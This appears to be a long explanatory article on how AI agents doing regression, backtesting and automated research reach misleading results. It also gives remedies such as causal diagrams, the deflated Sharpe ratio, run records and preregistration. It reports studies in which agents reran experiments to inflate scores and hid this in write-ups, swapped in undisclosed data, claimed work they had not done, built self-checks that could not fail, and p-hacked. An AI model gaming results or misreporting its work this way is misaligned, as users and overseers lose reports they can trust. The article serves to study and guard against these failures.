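| Treated | 90 plants, average growth 5 | 10 plants, average growth 2 | 4.7 |
| Untreated | 50 plants, average growth 5 | 50 plants, average growth 2 | 3.5 |

A regression of growth on treatment alone estimates the difference in average growth between treated and untreated plants, which is 1.2. If the analyst adds fungus as a second predictor, the regression compares treated and untreated plants with the same fungus status. Those plants grow equally well, so the coefficient on treatment drops to zero. Zero is the correct estimate of the treatment's effect on growth apart from preventing fungus, but it would badly mislead a grower deciding whether to buy the treatment.

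The variance of growth is 2.89. Fungus contributes 3² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.89 of this, and noise contributes the other 1. Treatment on its own accounts for 1.2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.36.

| | Treatment only | Treatment and fungus |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.36 / 2.89 = 0.12 | 1.89 / 2.89 = 0.65 |
| Variance of the errors | 2.53 | 1.00 |
| Estimated effect, on average | 1.2 | 0 |
| Typical 95% interval with 100 plants in all | 0.6 to 1.8 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

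The regression with fungus has five times the R² of the one without it and a narrower interval, but that interval excludes the true effect. An agent that ran both regressions would need a reason from outside their output to report the one without fungus.

### Why better scores point to the wrong regression

The second regression has a higher R² because fungus predicts growth, both in these plants and in any new ones from the same process. The higher R² is therefore not due to overfitting, and methods that guard against overfitting will also rank the second regression first.

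The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a widely used score for comparing models, rewards fit and charges a penalty for each coefficient. For an ordinary regression it is, up to a constant:

AIC = n × ln(average squared error) + 2 × number of coefficients

A lower score is better. With 100 plants, adding fungus to the regression lowers the first term by about 100 × ln(2.53), or 93, and raises the penalty by 2. The wrong regression therefore scores better by about 91 points, and analysts often treat a gap of 10 as decisive. The gap grows with the number of plants, while the penalty for the extra coefficient stays at 2.

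Cross-validation gives the same ranking, with an average squared error of about 1.0 for the regression with fungus and 2.6 for the one without. Bayesian analysts often use WAIC or an approximation to leave-one-out cross-validation instead. According to the course notes *Bayesian Regression Models 2*, both measure how well a model predicts new data, so they would have the same problem.

A better score wouldn't fix this, because the right regression depends on facts that aren't in the table. Suppose the treatment is useless, and the grower checked the plants for fungus first and then treated mostly healthy ones, 90 of the 140 without fungus and 10 of the 60 with it. The table would be identical to the one above, but the true effect would be zero, the regression that includes fungus would be correct, and the simple comparison of averages would be off by 1.2. Any procedure that uses only the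 table gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

The online companion *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror* quotes McElreath's warning about adding variables to a regression "without a clear idea of a causal model". In the fungus example, a date showing whether the fungus came before or after the treatment would be enough to choose between the two regressions, and a provenance check would supply that date.

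### What a misspecified model converges to

The econometrician Halbert White worked out what happens when an analyst fits a misspecified model to more and more data. His 1982 paper *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* concerns maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f(y; θ) the model's distribution with parameters θ. Under some technical conditions, including independent records, the estimates converge to the value θ* that minimizes

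E[ln g(y) − ln f(y; θ)]

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one. If the model is correct, the minimum is zero and θ* is the true value. If it is misspecified, the estimates still converge, but to the parameters of the closest distribution the model can produce. For a regression with normal errors of constant variance, the closest distribution is the one with the smallest average squared error. The straight line fitted to a curve in the first section therefore converges to the best straight line by that measure.

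White also derived the correct standard errors for this situation, and many statistics packages offer a version of them as "robust" standard errors. They describe the uncertainty about θ*, which may be far from the quantity the user wants. With 10,000 plants, the regression that includes fungus would give a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.04 for the effect of treatment, and robust standard errors would not widen it.

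In the fungus example, the regression on treatment and fungus gives the grower the wrong answer, but it is correctly specified as a description of growth given those two variables, so its divergence from the truth, the quantity used in White's theorem, is zero. The regression on treatment alone is misspecified if the analyst assumes normal errors with constant variance, because its errors have a variance of 1.81 among treated plants and 3.25 among untreated ones. It still converges to 1.2, since a difference between averages doesn't depend on the shape of the errors. With enough plants, the misspecification test in White's paper would reject the regression on treatment alone, even though it is the useful one, and pass the regression that includes fungus.

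The theorem doesn't cover spurious regression, because the records in a random walk depend on each other and the estimated slope doesn't converge to a fixed value, however long the series.

### When only prediction matters

Many users don't want to know what a treatment does. They want a forecast, and for them a misspecified model can be the right choice even when the analyst knows the correct form. The reason is that every extra coefficient has to be estimated, and estimates are noisy. Suppose a variable z really belongs in the regression with coefficient β. Leaving it out raises the average squared prediction error by β²v, where v is the part of z's variance that the other predictors can't account for. Keeping it raises the error by about σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of records. The smaller, misspecified model predicts better when:

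β²v < σ²/n

If β is 0.1 and both variances are 1, an analyst with fewer than about 100 records should leave z out. The case for simple models is therefore strongest when data are scarce and noisy and the omitted effects are weak. The gain from a simpler model can be real, as in Chen and Lim's advertising simulation, where the linear model forecast sales better than the correct one.

The fungus regression is also a good forecasting tool. A grower who has already inspected the plants and wants to know how much to expect from each should use it. This use is legitimate because the grower knows the fungus status when the forecast is needed, and nobody is using the coefficients to decide what to do.

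The second condition is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the grower sees the zero next to "treatment" and stops buying the treatment. Half of the plants used to be treated, so average growth falls by about 15%, from 4.1 to 3.5 per plant. The regression still predicts well because fungus affects growth exactly as before. Its R² even rises from 0.65 to 0.69, since half of all plants now have fungus and more of the variation in growth comes from it. A dashboard that tracked the model's accuracy would show a small improvement despite the lost growth.

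Spurious regressions are harder to defend, because they usually fail at forecasting too. Granger and Newbold point out that a naive forecast of no change does reasonably well for many economic series. A test on later periods will generally show that a regression on an unrelated random walk can't beat that forecast.

It often isn't clear whether a user wants a forecast ("Which customers will leave?") or an explanation of causes ("What is making customers leave?"), and an agent could answer both questions with the same regression. Questions about causes are the norm in economics. Whelan writes in *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration* that econometricians are usually asking whether x has an effect on y.

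### How agents handle causal questions

*CausalDS* (Leban and Sun, 2026) tested whether agents can recognize what a data table can show. Leban and Sun generated fictional scenarios from known causal models, so every question had an exact answer. For each scenario, the agent received a story describing which variables affect which, a data table and one task. The task was to make a prediction, estimate the effect of a treatment or identify the variables an analysis must leave out. In the harder versions, noisy measurements replaced some of the variables.

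Some of the questions could not be answered with any amount of data, and the agent was supposed to decline them. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation raises soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy makes it possible to estimate the effect of irrigation on the fields where the subsidy changed the farmer's decision. The question was about the average effect over all fields, which can't be estimated this way because the other fields may respond differently. Most of the agents treated the question as answerable.

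The current version of the study tests twelve agents, up from six in the first version, and each took two exams three times. One exam has 100 tasks in proportions meant to resemble real analytical work, and the other has 200 harder tasks. The table shows two results for eight of the agents. "Answerable" is the share of correct answers on yes-or-no and similar questions that had an answer. "Declining" is the share of correct decisions among the questions the agent should have declined or did decline.

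| Agent | Realistic exam: answerable | Realistic exam: declining | Hard exam: answerable | Hard exam: declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 96% | 78% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 52% | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 48% | 85% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 73% | 64% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60% | 79% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 59% | 88% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 96% | 34% | 86% | 49% |
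| Gemma 4 26B | 89% | 29% | 70% | 35% |

The figures for the realistic exam come from fewer than 20 questions per column in each run, so small differences between agents mean little. Claude Fable 5.1 also lost some marks there because its safety filters blocked some tasks. Still, it is clear that most agents did well on questions that had an answer, and that all except GPT-6 Astra often gave an answer to questions that had none.

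Predictive performance would not have revealed this. On the prediction tasks, ten of the twelve agents had almost the same median error, between 0.530 and 0.546 on the benchmark's scale. But on the realistic exam's questions about treatment effects, how often they correctly decided whether to decline ranged from 21% to 100%.

Leban and Sun also sorted the failures by cause. Of the wrong answers that came from faulty reasoning, 59% were answers to unanswerable questions, 19% were refusals to answer answerable ones, and 17% got the direction of an effect wrong. Of the 796 answers in the first group, 502 came from scenarios built like the irrigation story. Some agents came close to the right answer. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy reveals only part of the effect, then guessed that the graders would accept it anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 filled in the rest by assuming a linear relationship that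 isn't in the story.

Leban and Sun read the logs of the failed runs for eight of the agents. In 61% of the reasoning failures, the agent had already made the mistake when it first named a method, so checking the code or the fit afterward would not have helped.

In 60% of the materially wrong numerical answers, the estimate was within 25% of the true value, but its 95% interval did not contain the true value. In the first version of the study, the agents' 95% intervals for treatment effects contained the true value between 20% and 71% of the time, though these rates are based on at most seven questions per agent.

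The questions closest to the fungus example asked which variables an analysis must include or leave out. Every agent had a perfect median score on the tasks that asked for a causal diagram or a set of variables, and only 14 of the 10,800 graded answers failed because of a wrong set of control variables. So current agents can apply the rule that would have saved the grower, but CausalDS doesn't test whether they apply it unprompted. Its stories describe what affects what and its questions name the effect that the user wants, while a user who uploads a table and asks for the best-fitting model of growth provides neither piece of information.

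The scenarios also have no time dimension, so they don't test spurious regression. McCallum notes that economists have warned students about it since Granger and Newbold's paper, and agents have presumably been trained on many of these warnings. But the warnings may not stop agents from making the mistake, since the agents in Prasad and colleagues' experiment usually recognized a shortcut and used it anyway.

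### Three checks for a regression

As a first check, before fitting any model, the analyst draws a causal diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. In the plant example, the arrows run from treatment to fungus and from fungus to growth. To estimate the total effect of a treatment, the analyst adjusts for the common causes of treatment and outcome but not for anything downstream of the treatment.

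Common effects also have to stay out of a regression, because adding one can make unrelated variables look related. *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror* gives the example of newsworthiness and trustworthiness in research. If reviewers select studies for either quality, the two will be negatively correlated among the selected studies even if they are unrelated among all studies.

An agent should save the diagram before it sees any scores, because afterwards it can easily draw one that justifies the regression with the highest R². A person who knows the subject can review a diagram of six variables in a few minutes, without reading any code.

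The second check is residual diagnostics. Plotting the residuals in time order and computing the Durbin–Watson statistic will expose most spurious regressions, and plotting the residuals against each predictor will show when a straight line has been fitted to a curve. These diagnostics won't reveal the fungus error, because that regression's residuals are pure noise. The correct regression's residuals are less tidy, so an agent that used residuals to choose between the two would choose the wrong one.

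The third check is to run the whole analysis on simulated data with a known effect. For the plants, the analyst would:

1. write a short program that follows the diagram, with a treatment effect of 1.2;
2. generate a few hundred data sets of the same size as the real one;
3. run the agent's pipeline on each, including any automatic choice of variables;
4. compare the average estimate with 1.2, and count how often the 95% interval contains it.

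A pipeline that adds fungus would return an average close to zero, and the mistake would be obvious. An agent can do this in minutes, and the program is also a precise statement of what the agent believes about the data.

For drifting series, the known effect should be zero, so the analyst simulates unrelated series that drift like the real ones and records how large the test statistic gets by chance. Granger and Newbold concluded from their simulations that, with 50 periods, a t-value should exceed 11.2, rather than the usual 2.0, to count as significant. Xie and Zhu did the same for rank correlations at 2,000 periods and got thresholds of 0.813 for Spearman's and 0.597 for Kendall's. With these thresholds, 5% to 6% of unrelated pairs falsely tested as related, even when the random steps in the series were far from normally distributed.

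Tests with such high thresholds will miss many real relationships. Xie and Zhu construct two walks in which each step of one is an exact function of the matching step of the other, and their corrected tests detect the link no more often than chance. Testing the changes, or testing for cointegration, will often be more useful.

A simulation can only test the analysis under the causal assumptions that the analyst built into it. If the grower had treated the healthier plants, a simulation in which treatment prevents fungus would make the wrong regression look correct. Records of how the grower chose which plants to treat would show whether fungus influenced the choice. If the choice was random, fungus cannot have influenced it.

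## Automated research that keeps the best of many results

The checks on a regression all apply to a single analysis, but an agent will often run dozens and report only the best.

### The best of 45 worthless strategies

A backtest applies a trading strategy to past prices to see what it would have earned. Investors often judge the result by its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk:

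Sharpe ratio = (average yearly return − return on a safe asset) / standard deviation of yearly returns

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) showed in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* how easily a search inflates this ratio. Suppose a strategy is worthless, so its true Sharpe ratio is 0. Over y years, its average return will differ from the safe return by chance, with a standard error equal to the yearly standard deviation divided by √y. The Sharpe ratio divides by that standard deviation, so its standard error is 1/√y, or about 0.45 over five years. A single five-year backtest of a worthless strategy would reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 only about 1.3% of the time.

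If an agent tests N independent worthless strategies and keeps the best, the winner's Sharpe ratio averages about:

expected best = (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(eN))]

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 45 strategies, the two z-values are 2.01 and 2.40. The bracketed term is 2.24, and multiplying it by 0.45 gives a Sharpe ratio of about 1.

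| Worthless strategies tried | Average Sharpe ratio of the best, five years of data | Years of data needed to hold that average at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

The winner's Sharpe ratio grows slowly with the number of strategies tried, which makes the problem harder to notice. An agent that has tried 10,000 strategies will report one with a ratio of 1.7, which looks good even though the expected ratio on new prices is 0. A rule that flags absurdly high ratios, such as 10, probably wouldn't catch it.

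### Correcting for the number of tries

The usual test asks whether the winner's Sharpe ratio is clearly above zero. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare it with the expected best of N worthless strategies instead. Leaving out their adjustment for returns that don't follow a normal distribution, the formula is roughly:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((observed Sharpe ratio − expected best) / standard error)

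Φ turns the result into a probability, and values near 1 are evidence of real skill. A Sharpe ratio of 1 from a single five-year backtest gets 0.99. If it is the best of 45 tries, it gets 0.50, because luck alone would produce a best Sharpe ratio of 1 on average. The best of 45 would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2 to reach 0.99.

The correction works only with an accurate count of tries. Suppose an agent reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 as the best of 45 tries. The correction lowers this to 0.87. If the agent had tried 1,000 strategies but left out the ones it abandoned early, the right figure would be 0.54. The count alone is not enough, because 45 small variations on one trading rule are not 45 independent tries. The analyst needs the results of every try to judge how much they overlap.

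### Agents that rerun until the score rises

Current agents do search this way, sometimes knowing that it is misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. The benchmark for success was the improvement reported in a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

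Both agents struggled, then reran nearly identical training runs. Scores vary slightly between such runs, so the agents were letting chance improve their results. The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model. It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol didn't mention them in its write-up at all. Once Owen and Bye excluded these gains, Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, and Sol's achieved 15% of the human paper's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training.

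An agent can also mislead itself by keeping a change after a lucky score, because its next experiment then starts from a false baseline. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of 310 experiments in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the experiments that the agents read as improvements really beat the best result so far in that run, but later experiments built on 91% of the claimed improvements. In 150 experiments on hardware design, 29% of the claimed improvements were real and later experiments built on 52% of them. The agents' verdict hardly seems to have mattered in the hardware experiments, because they also built on 60% of the results that they read as no improvement.

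Some of the gain disappears when the data change. *Identical Runs, Different Results* compared coding agents and found that their improvements on the year of data they had tuned on shrank by two thirds on a later year. The later year may have been harder to improve on, so selection may not explain the whole drop. The paper also found that the highest scores came disproportionately from runs that broke the rules. A user who keeps the top-scoring run from a batch is therefore more likely to keep one that broke the rules.

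### Four experiments on AI scientist systems

An AI scientist system takes a research question, runs its own experiments and writes a paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen the answers in training. In this task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. For example, a rule might accept any sequence with exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape.

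The first experiment tested whether the systems would pick easy benchmarks. Each system had to choose 4 of 20 datasets, which had random names and came in random order. Luo and colleagues listed the best previous score for each, and these scores were higher for the easier datasets. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the 945 runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices when it could see the previous scores, compared with 18% when it couldn't.

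To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A system that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had used the test labels. They found no sign of this in 20 runs each of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. But four papers by The AI Scientist v2 reported test accuracies between 97% and 100%. In those runs the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it made up, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. The experimenters could detect the substitution from the scores only because they knew how much noise they had added. Agent Laboratory also made an undisclosed substitution in two runs.

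In the third experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. The researchers could make either measure look worse by flipping labels in one kind of sequence, then see which one the system reported. They found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose the measure that made their results look better. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, even when the colour measure would have looked better. When the prompt listed the colour measure first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often reported neither and used a metric of its own choosing.

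The strongest result came from the fourth experiment, on selection after seeing the results. Both systems run several candidate projects and use a language model to decide which to take further. Luo and colleagues gave this model sets of five candidates, ranked from best to worst in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score.

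| Candidate chosen, in 200 trials | Agent Laboratory: original | Agent Laboratory: test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2: original | AI Scientist v2: test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 picked the weakest candidate about half the time because that candidate now had the highest test score. The reversal would have changed nothing if the systems had chosen by training and validation scores. A careful person might also hesitate over a project with an excellent validation score and a poor test score, but that person should not have seen the test score before choosing.

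These results come from 2025 systems, and the version of The AI Scientist v2 in the experiment wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini, which is now far behind the best models. The finding about selection depends less on the model than the other findings do, because the flaw is in the system's design, which gives the component that picks the winner access to the test scores.

Luo and colleagues also measured how well an auditor can detect the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and planted it where the systems had rarely or never committed it themselves. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. For selection after seeing the results, the share of faulty projects it caught rose from 32%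 to 67%, because the logs contain the runs that the paper leaves out. The auditor also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites somewhat better figures from a 2026 version of the study, with 54% for the manuscript alone and 82% with the other files.

### Papers by newer agents

Newer agents are much more capable, but most still produce papers that don't match their own records. In *Into the Unknown*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 research directions each. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, had proposed these as follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The scientists also wrote down what a good follow-up would have to show. The agents had the original data and code, internet access and no time limit.

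None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common violations were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). For 23 papers, the agent had used held-out data during development. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed.

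The standard was strict, because one violation was enough to fail a paper. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. It passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, but ranked the companies' agents in the same order. So the ranking looks more trustworthy than the figure of 114.

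Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that in 58 of them the agent checked its own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of model at two settings, but its script scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that all experiments were complete, using the script's list of experiments instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, even though four planned runs were missing. As in the spreadsheet checks that could not fail, the agent compared its work only with itself.

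Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but came from the wrong run, experiment or metric, although reports on such failures tend to describe them as fabrication. In these samples, 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers passed a check that only searched the files for the number, so a reviewer who relied on that search would miss most of them.

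### One dataset, many AI analysts

A user can also get many results by asking many agents the same question, rather than having one agent run many analyses. A well-known study did this with human researchers, giving 29 teams the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this with language models. They ran four models a total of 4,946 times on three datasets: the referee data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. Every run had the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate, but the AI analyst chose how to clean the data and which statistical model to fit. A second AI reviewed each run for invalid methods and accepted 67%.

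The accepted runs still produced conflicting results. In the voter survey, the results differed even on whether watching more television news goes with a closer or looser link between people's ideology and policy positions. The differences came from ordinary choices, such as how many control variables to include and whether to pool the election years.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents analyzed trading records from the New York Stock Exchange, and a single choice in the analysis explained up to 95% of the variance in their answers to a given question. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both answers can be right, because dollar volume also reflects share prices. A user who saw only one result would not know that it depended on the unit.

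### Models asked to find support

Bertran and colleagues also varied what they told the analysts. Asking them to look for supporting results had a large effect, while calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest one. Across the three datasets, the share of accepted runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instruction than under the sceptical one.

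The reviewing AI rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive instruction, compared with 23% of those with a neutral one. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it, because many of the favourable analyses were individually defensible. A reviewer who sees one sound analysis at a time cannot know how many others the analyst tried. Beliefs can also steer the search. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents with different assigned personas explored different parts of the range of possible analyses.

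Trying analyses until one gives a significant p-value is called p-hacking. *Inference after coding agents* found that leading agents refused to select results this way in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another, so users can't count on agents to refuse.

The search for a favorable result can also involve the rule for deciding whether a hypothesis is supported, and a reviewer who checks only the significance threshold would miss this. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two coding agents had to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that best matched the hypothesis. One agent never loosened the significance threshold in its 20 runs, but in five of them it counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two coefficients was significant. It did this in one of 20 runs under the normal prompt. If there is no effect and the two tests are independent,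 this rule nearly doubles the chance of a false finding.

Researchers who use a language model to label texts can also exploit their choice of model and prompt wording. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested hypotheses for which no true difference existed. In 94.4% of cases, at least one combination of model and prompt made a difference look significant. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered this only to 69.7%. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that such a result can even look reproducible, because anyone who reruns the model and prompt that the researcher selected for their result may well get the same labels.

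### Backtests and the model's memory

When a language model makes the trading decisions, data leakage can also come from its training data, which may include information about which shares rose during the backtest period. A provenance check on the table will not find this leakage, because the future information is in the model and not in any column.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that language models could recall the exact values of some economic and financial figures from before the end of their training data. Telling a model to use only what people knew at the time did not reliably prevent this. Hiding company names did not either, because models could often work out which company a text described. When a model is tested on a period covered by its training data, such recall makes it impossible to tell whether the model is forecasting or remembering.

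The same thing happens outside finance. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' analysts recalled the published findings on football referees instead of analysing the data. In the Epoch AI experiment, a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the human paper in training. It got the highest score with a method based on that paper's technique, which its write-up never mentioned.

The remedy is to test the model only on dates after its training data end, which leaves little data for the test. Over a single year of prices, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is 1, so a good strategy with a true ratio of 1 would show a negative ratio about one time in six.

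### Plans, run records and a final test

The oldest protection against selection is preregistration, which means writing down the hypothesis, the data and the analysis before seeing any results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) explains why experiments on AI agents need it more than most. Searching for a favorable result does the most damage when an extra attempt takes little time or money and the researcher has many defensible options. In experiments on AI agents, an attempt takes seconds and costs pennies, and there are thousands of options. The same reasoning applies when an AI agent does the analysis.

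There is some evidence that a written plan narrows the range of answers. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's original result. But a planned method can still be wrong. A grower who had planned to control for fungus would have got the same wrong answer about the treatment.

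The plan also needs a date that the agent can't change. A plan for exploratory work can allow a search if it fixes the number of tries and the correction for them, such as "Test 45 strategies and report the deflated Sharpe ratio." When the choice is which language model to use, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes committing to an analysis that uses the next model released, which nobody can have tried yet.

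A record of every run shows how many tries the agent made and whether it followed the plan. It should list the settings, data and score of each run, including failed and abandoned ones. The software around the agent should write this record, since Sol's own account left out the reruns. Lee and colleagues told their agents exactly which records to keep, including a dated plan, training logs and a list of attempted work, but the required files or records were missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions.

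Good records also make it possible to trace each reported number to the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number with the labels in the agent's result files. Human reviewers confirmed 78 of 85 numbers that the program certified. It could certify only about a quarter of all the numbers, but most of the rest were traceable too, so an uncertified number needs checking but isn't necessarily wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers directly from the result files instead of retyping them. Such links can be kept on a large scale. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that agents in one project kept a ledger connecting 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

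If the records are missing, a user may still be able to estimate how selective an agent is. *Inference after coding agents* proposes rerunning the agent on many subsamples of the data to measure how much more often it picks an analysis when the result looks favourable. The method then uses this tendency to correct the reported result.

A final test set that is used only once, and not to make any choices, protects against selection even if nobody knows how many tries came before. In trading, the test period has to start after both the search and the model's training data end. A true Sharpe ratio of 1 is two standard errors above zero only after about four years of new prices, so most users will also have to rely on the correction for the number of tries.

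The last protection is to report the full spread of results instead of a single one. A chart of all 45 Sharpe ratios would show them scattered around zero with the highest at the edge, so readers would be unlikely to mistake that one for a discovery. When an analysis has several defensible versions, a similar chart shows whether the conclusion depends on one choice.

Such a chart covers only the analyses that somebody tried, and agents tend to try similar things. In the stock-exchange study, all 150 agents estimated trends with ordinary regression. None used relative changes, as 58% of human teams had for the same question. *When AI Analysts Disagree* also found consistent differences in style between model families, so running several different models should give a wider range of analyses than running one model many times.

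## Scientific models that looked right for the wrong reason

An agent can get a misleading score without making many attempts. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* gave agents 100 research tasks based on published papers. In one run, an agent tested ways of classifying waveforms and reproduced a published improvement to the decimal, but the improvement came from how the agent had made its data.

### Signals made from the formula that later cleaned them

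The agent had to sort noisy pulses into classes with a neural network. It didn't use recordings, and instead generated the pulses from a formula that rises quickly and then decays:

V(t) = A × (exp(−t/τ₂) − exp(−t/τ₁))

A sets the height of the pulse, τ₁ how fast it rises and τ₂ how slowly it fades. The experiment then went as follows:

1. The agent gave each class its own range of values for A, τ₁ and τ₂.
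2. It drew values from these ranges, calculated the pulses and added random noise.
3. The network classified the noisy pulses with an accuracy of 40%.
4. The agent fitted the same formula to each noisy pulse and replaced the pulse with the fitted curve.
5. The network classified the fitted curves with an accuracy of 68.8%.

The classes differed only in A, τ₁ and τ₂, which the fit in step 4 estimates, so the network received a cleaned-up copy of the values the agent had used to define the classes. The agent concluded that cleaning the input matters more than any other improvement, and its later steps brought accuracy to about 90%.

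Fitting a formula to a noisy signal is a legitimate way to remove noise, but it can also remove part of the signal. For a formula with p parameters and a pulse with n measured points, the average squared error after fitting is roughly:

error = (noise variance × p/n) + (squared distance from the true pulse to the nearest curve the formula can produce)

With 3 parameters and 300 points, the first term is only 1% of the original noise. The second term can be large on real recordings. For example, if one class of pulse has a small second peak, the fitted curve will erase that peak, which is the best clue to the class. In the agent's data the second term was zero because every pulse came from the formula, so the experiment could show the benefit of fitting but not its main drawback.

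Held-out data would not have revealed this, since the test pulses came from the same formula. Shuffling the class labels would not have either, because accuracy would have dropped to chance.

The published paper was probably *Application research of convolutional neural network and its optimization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which classified lightning pulses recorded by a network of sensors in Beijing. Fitting idealized waveforms also significantly improved recognition there, and the full set of optimizations raised it above 90%. The improvement from fitting was a real finding because lightning doesn't have to follow the formula, so the fit could have made recognition worse.

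### Why a matching number proves little

The agent's gain of 28.8 points matched the paper's, and the agent took this as validation. But a match is strong evidence only if a faulty analysis would probably have missed the number. Here the gain depended on settings that the agent controlled, including how much noise it added. With almost no noise, the network would have classified the raw pulses nearly perfectly, leaving little for fitting to improve. If the noise had been overwhelming, the network would have done badly both before and after fitting. Noise levels in between could produce gains of many sizes, so the 28.8 points may reflect the amount of noise the agent added rather than anything about lightning.

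An agent may also have seen the number it is trying to reproduce. Agents on the open-ended tasks could search the web, and the study's judge was instructed not to count a finding as independent if the agent had already read the answer.

In another run, the agent modelled the temperatures at which four related compounds break down, and fitted the model directly to the published values of about 377, 364, 348 and 330°C. It adjusted six parameters to minimize a penalty for missing those temperatures or getting their order wrong. The resulting model matched all four to about a tenth of a degree. The agent reported that it had found the mechanism behind the ordering, and an automatic grader gave it 0.9 out of 1 for agreeing with the paper's conclusion. But six adjustable parameters can usually match any four numbers. A better test would have been to fit a simpler model to three of the compounds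 and predict the fourth.

A third agent had to learn the behaviour of a chaotic system from sparse, noisy observations. Instead, it typed in the system's known equations and ran them from the exact initial conditions of the test cases. Its error was 0.0, compared with 0.21 for the best published method. The agent estimated the system's one constant from the data as 8.004, but its program then replaced the estimate with the textbook value of 8. This run was the easiest of the three to catch, since nobody should be able to forecast a chaotic system perfectly from noisy observations.

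### How common these failures were

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* covers 800 runs, in which eight agents each attempted all 100 tasks. In 350 of them (43.8%), the agent got a good result for the wrong reason, such as a hidden bug, a leak or luck. In 552 runs (69.0%), the agent tested a model on data it had created or relied on some other shortcut. A run can count towards both figures.

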